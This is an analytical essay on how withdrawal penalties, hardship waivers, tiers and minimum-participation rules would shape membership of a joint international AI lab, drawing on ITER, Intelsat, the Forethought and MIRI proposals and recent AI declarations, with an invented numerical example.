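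Euratom, which hosts the ITER reactor, is the only member that can never withdraw. It pays about 45 percent of the construction cost, against about 9 percent for each of the others, and the reactor stands on its territory, so its departure would end the project. Euratom accepted this restriction along with the role of host, which Japan had also competed for because the host gets much of the work and many of the jobs. If several countries wanted to host a joint AI lab's main data centres, the lab could ask the chosen host to give up its right to withdraw.

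### States that stayed out

Clear cases of a state refusing to join because of exit terms are hard to find. The closest may be the United States' refusal to join the League of Nations. President Wilson had a right of withdrawal added to the League's covenant in 1919 to satisfy American critics. A member could leave on two years' notice, provided it had fulfilled all its international obligations by then.

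Some senators worried that other countries could use this condition to keep the United States in. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's first reservation would have made the United States the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1919 and again in 1920. The main dispute was over the duty to defend other members, so an easier exit would probably not have been enough to win approval.

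Governments that stayed out of research facilities gave other reasons. According to a paper put before the Belgian Chamber of Representatives in 1966 and 1967, Britain hesitated to join ESO because it was already paying for other expensive projects and planned a Commonwealth observatory in the southern hemisphere. Britain joined in 2002 and built a telescope as part of its entry payment. Brazil signed an agreement to join in 2010 but never completed its accession, largely because of the cost, and ESO suspended the process in 2018.

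Exit terms may have influenced more decisions than these records show. A government that says it won't sign because it might want to leave admits it would be an unreliable partner, so it has good reason to cite money instead. A successful objection, such as Switzerland's to a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty, can also leave no trace in the list of members. Early drafts of treaties and governments' comments on them are the best places to look for such objections.

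## How a joint AI lab differs, and what its proponents say about membership

Most formal models of joining international agreements describe states that cut pollution. The members of a joint AI lab would instead build something they could copy, take home and use against each other. This changes who wants to join, who wants to leave and whom the founders are willing to admit.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

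A lab's models could be a club good, and extending Harstad's participation game shows how much this could matter. Suppose the lab publishes safety research, which benefits every state, and also builds models that only members may use. Let access to the models be worth *k* to a member for each partner it has, in units of *c*²/*b*, because more partners bring more chips and engineers. A state then gains by joining as long as

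*m* ≤ 3 + 2*k*.

If *k* is 0, the limit is the usual three members. If *k* is 1, it is five, and if *k* is 3.5, it is ten. Withholding the models therefore allows broader membership without reducing any member's obligations.

However, the effect depends on how far the lab leads the market. Companies already sell frontier models, so an outsider gives up only the difference between the lab's model and the best one it can buy, which would be little or nothing if the lab trailed the market.

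The founders may also not want every applicant, because new members would use up computing time, whereas another country can breathe clean air without leaving less for the rest. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it for another country's hospitals takes chips that the existing members could have used. A lab could therefore stay small because its members turn others away, a possibility that the emission models don't include.

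### Knowledge that leaves with a member

When Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, it took nothing from the other members. But a state that leaves a joint AI lab keeps what its engineers learned there, so the other members have reason to want a heavier exit penalty.

They also have reason to keep the group small. If each member has a 2 percent chance per year of leaking the lab's methods, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10 percent with five members and 33 percent with twenty. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposed a multinational project in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. One reader objected that preventing the technology from spreading might be impossible, and that this alone could outweigh the arguments for the project.

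A joint lab can limit what members take with them when they leave. Members could use its models without seeing how the lab trained them, or each could work on only one part of the system. These limits would make leaving less tempting, but they would also make membership less valuable to a government that joins partly to build up its own industry.

The gain from leaving may also grow over time. A state that abandons an emissions target saves roughly the same amount each year, but a lab's methods accumulate, so a deposit that was large enough at the signing may later be too small. Staying becomes more valuable too, since members of a successful lab can expect better models. Whether the gain from leaving grows faster than the value of staying probably depends on whether the departing state could use the methods without the lab's computers. A member with its own large data centres is the most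 likely to find leaving attractive after a breakthrough.

That is an argument for a penalty that rises as the lab succeeds. Such a penalty would be easier to accept than one that is heavy from the start, because a government that soon discovers it made a mistake could leave while the penalty was still light. A government that expects trouble in later years would still worry about it.

### Capacity and rivalry

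The standard models assume that all states are identical, so losing one member is as bad as losing any other. Suppose instead that one state holds 50 percent of the relevant chips, talent and money, three states hold 10 percent each, and twenty hold 1 percent each. A lab with only the four largest states would have 80 percent of these resources, while a lab with the 23 states other than the largest would have 50 percent.

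Exit terms that drive away ten of the small states therefore do much less damage than terms that drive away the largest one. But the largest state is also the hardest to bind. It could build a lab by itself, so it would lose less by staying out, and it could make the best use of whatever it took when it left. On the other hand, if the lab would fail without a particular state, that state can't free-ride on it, and so has a stronger reason to join than a member of a large climate treaty does.

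The standard models also assume that a state cares only about its own payoff, but governments care about their position relative to rivals too, particularly when a technology has military uses. The table gives an example with two rivals, A and B, in which B can run the lab with other partners if A stays out.

| | Gain to A | Gain to B | A's gain minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
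| B joins, A stays out | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| Both join | 10 | 12 | −2 |

If A cares only about its own gain, it joins and is glad the lab exists. If A cares only about its position relative to B, it would prefer no lab, but it still joins if B is going ahead, because falling 2 behind is better than falling 8 behind. Admitting A would raise B's gain from 8 to 12 but reduce its lead from 8 to 2, so B will keep A out if it cares mostly about its lead.

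Rivalry therefore makes outside states more eager to join a lab that is going ahead, but makes its members less willing to admit them. It also makes members want a larger exit penalty, because a partner that leaves with the lab's methods becomes a competitor.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed proposal for membership is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought describes the proposal as a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

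The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other governments and large companies could buy in later. Members would contribute money, goods or services, and would need the project's approval to train AI systems above a set size. That would be a very deep commitment for the United States, whose companies train such systems now, and a shallow one for New Zealand.

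Votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the eight other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States could veto any of them. Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the other members could not vote to punish the United States for breaking it.

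Forethought relies on physical safeguards instead. Half of the project's computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists, so Forethought evidently also expects the temptation to defect to be greatest when the project succeeds.

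These safeguards would protect the weights better than the know-how. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and Forethought mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. If an American company did the work and the United States left, most of the people who understood the system would already work for that company.

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Whether a member could leave would depend on the default rule in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, which is unclear for an institution like this one. The arrangement is temporary, since members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI being developed or in 2045, whichever comes first. But the eight smaller founders could be outvoted on most questions for nearly two decades without a clear right to leave. Daßler and colleagues' theory predicts that weak states will hesitate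 to join on such terms.

Forethought's rules for non-members could nevertheless work as an exit penalty. A non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not trained a large model without permission and has not attacked a member. Non-members in good standing can buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Other non-members are excluded from all AI-related trade.

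A member that left because of a financial crisis and did not start a rival project could presumably keep its good standing, but it would lose its vote and its right to buy the most advanced chips. The draft does not settle what would happen to its equity. A member that left to train its own frontier model would lose everything. This is a kind of state-contingent penalty that depends on what the country does after leaving, so nobody has to judge its government's motives. The penalty would work badly against the United States, since the other members could hardly cut the largest AI economy out of AI trade without hurting themselves.

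Good standing also makes staying out more comfortable. Forethought wants this because a country that benefits from the project has less reason to steal from it or race against it. But the guaranteed benefit is small. Half of the reserved 10 percent is divided equally among countries and half by population, so if nearly every country qualified, one with 1 percent of the world's people would get less than 0.1 percent of the equity.

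### The satellite precedent

The proposal takes its name from Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a closer precedent than CERN because countries will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Forethought also regards Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a strategically important technology together.

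Intelsat began in 1964 with a small group of mostly Western countries, and the United States held a 61 percent share. Permanent agreements replaced the temporary founding ones in 1973, when Intelsat had more than eighty members. No country could then cast more than 40 percent of the votes. The United States accepted losing its majority once the system was working. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik.

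Under Intelsat's permanent agreements, a member could leave on three months' notice, and the organisation paid it for its share of the investment. This is almost the reverse of an exit penalty, and it did not prevent Intelsat from growing. But a departing member could not take the satellites with it, and would have needed rockets and a great deal of money to launch its own. Intelsat is therefore a better precedent for starting an AI lab with a small group and temporary terms than for letting members leave easily.

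### Other designs

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits fairly among themselves. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately leave aside whether the ban is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it. Those rules would have to include terms for leaving, because a member that could leave freely could also escape the ban.

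In the same year, Lewis Ho and co-authors compared the functions of four possible international institutions for AI. One, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops advanced AI and gives poorer societies access to it. Another would bring researchers together to work on safety on a scale like CERN's. They recognised that spreading access could also spread dangerous technology. Their paper does not draft membership terms, so it gives no guidance on how large the penalty for leaving should be.

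Designs for a "CERN for AI" mostly start from Europe. The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint has tiers of membership and puts the cost of the first three years at €30 to €35 billion. With tiers, a member in financial trouble could drop to a lower tier instead of leaving, paying less and losing access to the most sensitive work.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, proposed another multinational effort with researchers in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2025), their blueprint calls on states to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent because so few actors control advanced AI. That argument should appeal most to countries that can't build frontier models alone. If they don't join, they will depend on someone else's lab, so they may accept stricter exit terms than the United States would.

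The European Future AI Lab will show how far such countries are prepared to go. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists its backers as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the European Commission. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Telecompaper puts the initial funding at over €1 billion, and Libnanews reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. These sums are far below the $1 trillion or so that Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Seven countries is a respectable number for a founding group, but the lab is still very narrow when measured by capacity.

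The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, wants an agreement to stop its development rather than a lab to build it. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and track the chips needed for it. A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition also found in arms control treaties. During those twelve months, it would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving.

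This may be the harshest exit term in any of the proposals, though it involves no payment. A government could leave but would not regain the freedom that was probably its reason for leaving. The draft also allows protective measures against any state, member or not, that tries to build a prohibited system. States therefore can't avoid the prohibition by staying out, which removes one of the usual reasons for not joining but could also lead governments to oppose the whole agreement.

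### A few founders or nearly every country

Forethought wants few founders because a small group can agree faster, and because the nine countries it proposes either already share secrets or have power over the supply of chips. It suggests that the other democracies first form a coalition, since they would have more influence bargaining as a group than separately. They would then strike a deal with the United States, and only after that invite more countries. Downs and colleagues recommended a similar sequence in 1998.

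Forethought concedes that the founding group it proposes is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world. It also accepts that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which could reduce the danger of a race or a war. It prefers the smaller group because it thinks a UN project is less feasible, would concede more to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

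Taiwan's case shows that breadth is hard to judge by capacity alone. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Forethought counts access to them among the project's attractions for the United States, but leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join. Both could join later, but neither would help write the original terms.

The case for near-universal membership rests on a different aim, which is to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable system. An agreement among four of the five states able to build one would leave the danger largely in place, and the four would fall behind the fifth while they held back. The consortium proposal and MIRI's draft both need every capable state for this reason. Small states without large data centres matter much less, unless companies could move there to avoid the ban.

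The two sides disagree partly about the institution's purpose. A lab that mainly provides its members with good models can work with just a few members, and adding more increases the security risks. A ban on dangerous development works only if it covers nearly all the relevant capacity, and one departure could undo it. The ban therefore needs both broad membership and very strict exit terms, the combination that hardship makes hardest to achieve. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that the political will for it does not yet exist.

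Forethought's proposal aims for some depth and some breadth. The project's founders would run a deep agreement, while everyone else would only have to refrain from training large models. Most countries would give up nothing by agreeing to this, because they were not going to train any. For China, it would be nearly as demanding as membership, and in return China would get a small share of a project in which its main rival held a majority. This would weaken China's relative position, so it might well prefer to keep building its own systems and accept exclusion from the project's trade.

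### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, requires little of states, yet they did not readily sign it. This suggests that depth is not the main obstacle to breadth. Its signatories promise common methods for evaluating frontier models, alerts about serious incidents and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise ways to shut down their models, and outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadlines, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that it contains no shared risk limits.

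The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The text stayed open to others, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Neither the United States nor China signed, although Stanciuc notes that the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

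The declaration is broader if we count companies as well as countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though their government did not, while Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration therefore covers more of the world's AI capacity than its list of countries suggests, for as long as these companies choose to honour it.

Other recent declarations attracted quite different groups.

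| Declaration | Signatories | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | General support for open, inclusive and ethical AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | A call for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 countries by the second day, without the United States or China | Common evaluation methods and incident alerts, without deadlines or risk limits |
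| Pax Silica declaration, reported in November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | Working groups on protecting AI supply chains |

In the September call, which sounds the most ambitious, leaders ask for mandatory tests and an oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but a government can ask for these without yet accepting either. The call has more than twice as many signatories as the Paris Call, so stronger language does not always mean that fewer countries sign.

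Vagueness can even lead a country to reject an agreement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 signatures on the Paris AI summit agreement. Britain refused to sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Britain did sign the Paris Call, which covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It may have had other reasons to change its mind, but it was willing to sign a more specific text.

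The United States objected in 2025 to regulation itself. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much of it could hold the industry back. Common evaluation standards would require little of Bahrain, which has no leading AI developer, but could constrain several of the largest American companies. The same document can therefore be shallow for most signatories and fairly deep for the country whose membership matters most.

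These declarations are weak evidence about a treaty. The hosts invited different countries to each, the count of nine was taken early, while that text was still open, and none of the declarations penalizes a country for leaving. They do suggest that founders can't expect to bring in the United States or China merely by asking less of them. The United States did sign the Pax Silica declaration, which Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* describes as setting up five working groups without immediate trade restrictions. That declaration is also shallow, but it covers supply chains that the American AI industry depends on.

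## A worked example of the best exit penalty for a joint AI lab

An exit penalty makes a joint AI lab less likely to fall apart, but it also makes membership riskier for a state that might have to leave. The small example below shows how these two effects combine. It isn't based on a published model and all its numbers are invented, so it can't be used to set the penalty in a real treaty.

### Ten states and one penalty

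Ten states are considering a joint AI lab. If the lab holds together, the first state gains 10, the second 20, and so on up to 100 for the tenth, which makes 550 altogether. If it breaks up, nobody gains anything.

Each state has a 30 percent chance of hardship. A member in hardship loses 200 if it stays, or it can leave and pay a penalty of *P*, and it chooses whichever is cheaper. Members may also be tempted to leave with the lab's methods. The most that any of them could gain this way is *T*, which is 100 to begin with. The lab's chance of holding together is

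*s* = 0.2 + 0.8*P*/*T*,

up to a maximum of 1. Without a penalty, the lab survives one time in five. Once the penalty equals the largest temptation, no member profits by leaving to exploit the others. Hardship exits do not break up the lab.

A state that would gain *b* joins if

*s* × *b* ≥ 0.3 × (the smaller of *P* and 200).

The left side is what the state expects to gain from the lab, and the right side is what it expects to lose through hardship. If the two are equal, the state joins. The total value of the lab is *s* times the combined gains of its members. Penalties do not reduce this total, because they only move money between states.

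| Penalty | Chance that the lab holds together | Smallest gain that makes joining worthwhile | Members | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| 50 | 60% | 25 | 8 | 312 |
| 100 | 100% | 30 | 8 | 520 |
| 200 | 100% | 60 | 5 | 400 |

With no penalty, every state joins because it has nothing to lose, but the lab usually collapses. A penalty of 50 drives away the two states with the least to gain. Doubling it to 100 drives away nobody else, because the lab becomes reliable enough to make up for the extra risk. Raising it above 100 makes the lab no more stable and only drives away members. The best penalty is therefore 100, which is just enough to offset the temptation to leave.

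Founders would not know the temptation exactly, and in this example it is safer to err on the high side. Setting the penalty 30 too low, at 70, reduces the lab's value to 395, while setting it 30 too high, at 130, reduces it only to 490. This is because a penalty that is too low puts every member's gain at risk, whereas one that is slightly too high loses only the member with the least to gain.

### A larger temptation

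Suppose the lab's methods become more valuable to a departing member, so that *T* is 200. A lab with a penalty of 100 now attracts six members and produces a value of 270, because it holds together only 60 percent of the time. A lab with a penalty of 200 attracts five members and produces 400. The best penalty still covers the temptation, but the best lab now has five members instead of eight.

This rule fails when the temptation is larger than the loss from hardship. If *T* is 300, a penalty of 300 keeps the lab from breaking up, and five states still join. But a member in hardship would rather stay and lose 200 than pay 300 to leave, and nobody receives what it loses. These losses average 60 per member, or 300 in total, which reduces the lab's value from 400 to 100. With a penalty of 180, only three states join and the lab survives 68 percent of the time, but its value is higher, at about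 184.

Waiving the penalty for members in genuine hardship removes the conflict. With *T* and *P* both at 100, no state risks anything by joining, so all ten join and the lab produces the full 550.

### What the example leaves out

The states in the example ignore the money they would receive when others leave. If each leaver's payment were divided equally among the other nine states, every state would expect to receive 30, the same amount it expects to pay. All ten would then join at a penalty of 100, even without a waiver. Sharing the payments works less well if some states are more likely than others to need to leave, or if governments are cautious. Paying 100 during a financial crisis would hurt a government much more than receiving 30 in a good year would help it.

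The lab's value also depends on whether the other members can use what a leaver gives up. Suppose the penalty is a share in a data centre that then stands idle. With *T* at 100, the best penalty is still 100, but the lab is worth 280 instead of 520. With *T* at 200, a penalty of 200 makes the lab worth only 100, so the founders would do slightly better with no penalty. A cash deposit is therefore better than a forfeited asset that nobody else can run.

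In the example, a state's gain doesn't depend on which others join, which is unrealistic. Suppose the state that gains 20 is the only supplier of a vital machine, and everyone's gains are halved without it. At a penalty of 100, the supplier stays out. Three other states then stay out too, because half their gain no longer covers the risk of hardship, and the lab is left with five members and a value of 200. Cutting the penalty to 28 for everyone would bring the supplier in, but the value would rise only to 229, because the lab would hold together only 42 percent of the time. Keeping the penalty at 100 and paying the supplier 10 to join would raise the value to 540.

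The example also omits covert breach, in which a member copies the lab's methods without leaving and so never pays the exit penalty. If the lab catches half of such copying and fines it 100, the expected fine is 50, so a member that would gain 100 from copying will stay and copy. Deterring it would take a fine of 200. Founders can set this fine separately from the exit penalty, and it need not discourage a state from joining if the state's only fear is that hardship will force it to leave.

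Small secret projects are the hardest to catch. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says that work on new approaches to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. It relies partly on whistleblowers, and would oblige members to offer them asylum. The agreement behind a joint lab could include the same obligation, though a government might be reluctant to promise asylum to an ally's engineers.

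Finally, the example assumes that a state that leaves pays the full penalty. If the treaty sets a penalty of 100 but the lab holds deposits of only 60 and cannot collect the rest, the effective penalty is 60. Eight states then join, but the lab is worth 354 instead of 520. Where members cannot observe each other's circumstances, Huysmans and Crombez would fix the penalty so that leaving lawfully costs no more than leaving in breach of the treaty, though this may be too low to deter every opportunistic exit.

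### Who decides what counts as hardship

Several changes to the treaty could soften the trade-off. The table shows the effect of each in the example with a temptation of 100, under assumptions explained below.

| Design | Members | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 100 | 8 | 520 |
| Penalty waived for hardship, no mistakes | 10 | 550 |
| Penalty that grows with access | 9 | 540 |
| Trial period with free exit | 9 | 540 |
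| Lower tier with half the benefits | 10 | 475 |
| Minimum of eight members | 8 | 520 |
| Bonus for staying, paid for by members | 10 | 550 |

A hardship waiver looks best, but a panel would have to decide which states deserve it, and it could make mistakes. If it sometimes grants the waiver to a state that is leaving to exploit the others, the penalty has to be higher to deter such states. If it also sometimes refuses a state in real hardship, that state has to pay the higher penalty.

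| Share of both kinds of case that the panel gets wrong | Penalty needed | Members | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 | 550 |
| 20% | 125 | 10 | 550 |
| 30% | 143 | 9 | 540 |
| 50% | 200 | 8 | 520 |

The waiver can work with an imperfect panel. All ten states still join if the panel is wrong a fifth of the time, but a panel that decides at random is no better than having no waiver.

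The panel's independence may be a bigger problem than its accuracy. If the remaining members share the penalty, they profit from refusing waivers, so they should not decide who gets one. A government can also cause its own hardship, for example by cutting its research budget and then claiming that it can't afford its dues. The treaty could limit waivers to events that outsiders can check, such as a sovereign default or an invasion, but it would then deny waivers to some governments with good reasons to leave.

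A penalty can sometimes replace the panel. In Rosendorff and Milner's account of trade agreements, the institution checks only that a government has paid to use the escape clause, not whether it needed to. A government that pays a substantial penalty and keeps its other promises shows that the pressure was real. This is of little use to a state whose hardship is that it has run out of money. Payment is also less reliable evidence of hardship in a joint lab, because a state may find it worth paying to leave with the lab's methods even in good times.

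Alternatively, the lab could keep a leaver's deposit for some years and return it if the state has not built a rival. The lab would then judge the state's actions, which are easier to observe than its reasons for leaving. According to the MIRI draft, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, is hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. Below 100 chips, detection may become quite difficult. The lab could therefore fairly safely make the refund conditional on the state not training a frontier model, but not on the state keeping the lab's methods secret. The refund would also come too late for a government that needs the money during the crisis.

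### Penalties that start low

The treaty could raise the penalty as members gain access to more of the lab's methods, instead of charging 100 from the first day. Suppose the temptation and the penalty both rise steadily from 0 to 100 over the life of the treaty, and hardship is equally likely at any time. A member that leaves in hardship then pays 50 on average. This cuts the expected loss from 30 to 15, so a state that gains 20 is now willing to join, and the lab is just as stable as before.

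It is difficult to keep the penalty as large as the gain from leaving. If a breakthrough raises the value of the methods from 40 to 100 in a month while the penalty is still 40, a member can leave with a net gain of 60. The treaty could require a year's notice, during which the member would receive no new methods, and calculate the penalty at the end of that year. Deposits would also have to grow, so governments would have to put in more money just as leaving became more attractive.

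Members could limit access to the methods instead of charging more for it. In a reply to a reader, Forethought notes that Intelsat shared all its technical information and suggests that an AGI project could share only some. Similarly, ITER's agreement (available on EUR-Lex) requires members to give each other free licences to much of the technology they bring to the project, but not to trade secrets and know-how. If a member supplies parts that depend on a secret, it must let the ITER organisation use the secret to build and run the reactor, but other members may have to pay for it.

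In the example, suppose the temptation is 200, and such limits halve it but reduce every member's gain by a tenth. The founders can then lower the penalty to 100, and the lab has seven members and a value of 441, compared with five members and a value of 400 without the limits. If the limits instead reduced each gain by a fifth, the value would be 392, slightly less than without them.

Limits like these make the agreement shallower. In a related model, where deeper cooperation changes the chance that a state will leave, Richardson and Stahler find that the risk of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, but never so far that the risk disappears. For a lab, this suggests that if members share so little that nobody would ever want to leave, they are probably sharing too little for the lab to be useful.

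A trial period lowers the penalty differently, by letting members leave without paying it for the first few years. Suppose half of all hardship appears during the trial. The chance of having to pay the penalty then falls from 30 to 15 percent, and a ninth state joins. This assumes that the lab has nothing worth taking during the trial. If the lab shares its best methods early, members can take them and leave without penalty, but if it shares nothing, governments learn little about whether membership suits them.

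The end of the trial could also cause exits. Huysmans and Crombez find that when members can leave at any time, a member in trouble tends to wait, because it benefits if things improve and can still leave if they get worse. A deadline after which the exit penalty is 100 removes this reason to wait. A government with doubts may leave on the last day without a penalty, although it would have stayed if the penalty had remained low for another year. Raising the penalty gradually after the trial would reduce this effect.

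Founders can also adopt the terms on a trial basis, as Intelsat's first members did when they promised to renegotiate their temporary agreements. According to Forethought, the talks began in February 1969 and the new terms took effect in February 1973. Four years was tolerable for a satellite network, but an AI lab could change completely in that time. The founders would need to specify which exit terms apply during the talks, or a member could use the uncertainty to leave with little penalty.

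### Tiers of membership

A lower tier could offer some of the benefits without the secrets, and therefore without the exit penalty. Gilligan's argument that an agreement can be both broad and deep if members have different obligations supports this. Gilligan also describes a model in which a dominant state asks every member for the same percentage of its national income. Small states are unwilling to pay that much, so the dominant state may exclude them to keep the percentage high. With tiers, they could pay less and stay in.

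The lower tier's weakness is that it may attract states that would otherwise have been full members. Suppose the lower tier offers half the lab's benefits and has no exit penalty. The two states that had stayed out now join it. But a state that gains 50 from the lab expects 20 as a full member, after allowing for hardship, and 25 in the lower tier, so it moves down. The states that gain 30 and 40 do the same. All ten states now belong to the lab, but only five are full members, and the total value falls from 520 to 475.

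A less generous lower tier would tempt fewer full members to switch to it, but it would also do less for the states it was meant to attract. The founders could instead decide which states may use it, and exclude those with large data centres, but that would require separate negotiations with many governments. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same agreement is wasteful, because some would comply for less, while tailoring an agreement to each state multiplies the work of negotiating. Two or three standard tiers are probably a reasonable compromise for a lab with ten members.

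### A minimum number of members

In the experiments by McEvoy and colleagues, minimum participation rules often brought players in, although a single refusal could block the agreement. In the example, such a rule brings in no more states. At a penalty of 100, eight states join anyway, so a minimum of eight changes nothing and a minimum of ten prevents the lab from forming. The other two states stay out because they expect to lose 20 and 10 by joining, not because they are free-riding, and the rule does not change those losses.

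A minimum participation requirement would be more useful for the lab's safety research, which also benefits outsiders. It could also protect states that join early, because they could accept a heavy exit penalty knowing that it would apply only if the important partners were bound too. To do this, the treaty should name the states it needs or require a share of computing capacity, because a minimum number of members could be reached without the governments that have chips.

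Any state whose ratification the treaty requires can hold out for better terms. The ITER agreement required all seven members to ratify it, and provided for a meeting of the signatories if it had not taken effect within a year. But the others could not go ahead without a missing member unless they changed the agreement. The states founding a joint lab could agree in advance to start a smaller version after a year if some states had not ratified. This would weaken a holdout's position as long as the smaller version was worth having.

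### Benefits for staying

Founders could reward members that stay instead of charging those that leave. In the example, a bonus of 100 deters a tempted member just as well as a penalty of 100, because a member that leaves gives up the bonus. But if all ten states join, seven on average will stay, and their bonuses would total 700, more than the 550 that the whole lab is worth.

The members could pay for the bonus themselves. If each pays in 70 at the start and those that stay share the money, each of seven stayers receives 100. A state that leaves loses 70, and one that stays gains 30. This is the same as a penalty of 100 shared among the other members, and it attracts all ten states for the same reason. The main advantage is that the lab already has the money when a member leaves. The main drawback is that every government must find the 70 before the lab has produced anything.

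Benefits in kind can be cheaper. Intelsat gave its members a return on their capital and free access to its inventions and technical data. It also awarded them contracts in proportion to their investment, as long as their prices and quality were competitive. Forethought's AGI project would let its members buy frontier chips. Among the environmental treaties that Bernauer and colleagues studied, those that offered assistance had much higher ratification, though negotiators may have offered it where they most needed members.

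A benefit deters a member from leaving only if the member would lose it by leaving. A state that withdraws from ITER keeps its licences, so they give it a reason to join but not to stay. A joint lab would do better to offer future models and computing time, which it can stop providing to a member that leaves.

Harstad thinks governments have few rewards and punishments available. Economic sanctions tend to be ineffective and costly to impose, and cash transfers are politically difficult and need money that governments rarely have to hand. Market access is one of the few rewards left. The members of a lab could offer each other preferential access for AI products, but most would already have trade agreements that limit how differently they may treat outsiders. And a country with good models of its own would lose little by giving up the lab's, so the benefits would have least effect on the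 members best able to build a rival.
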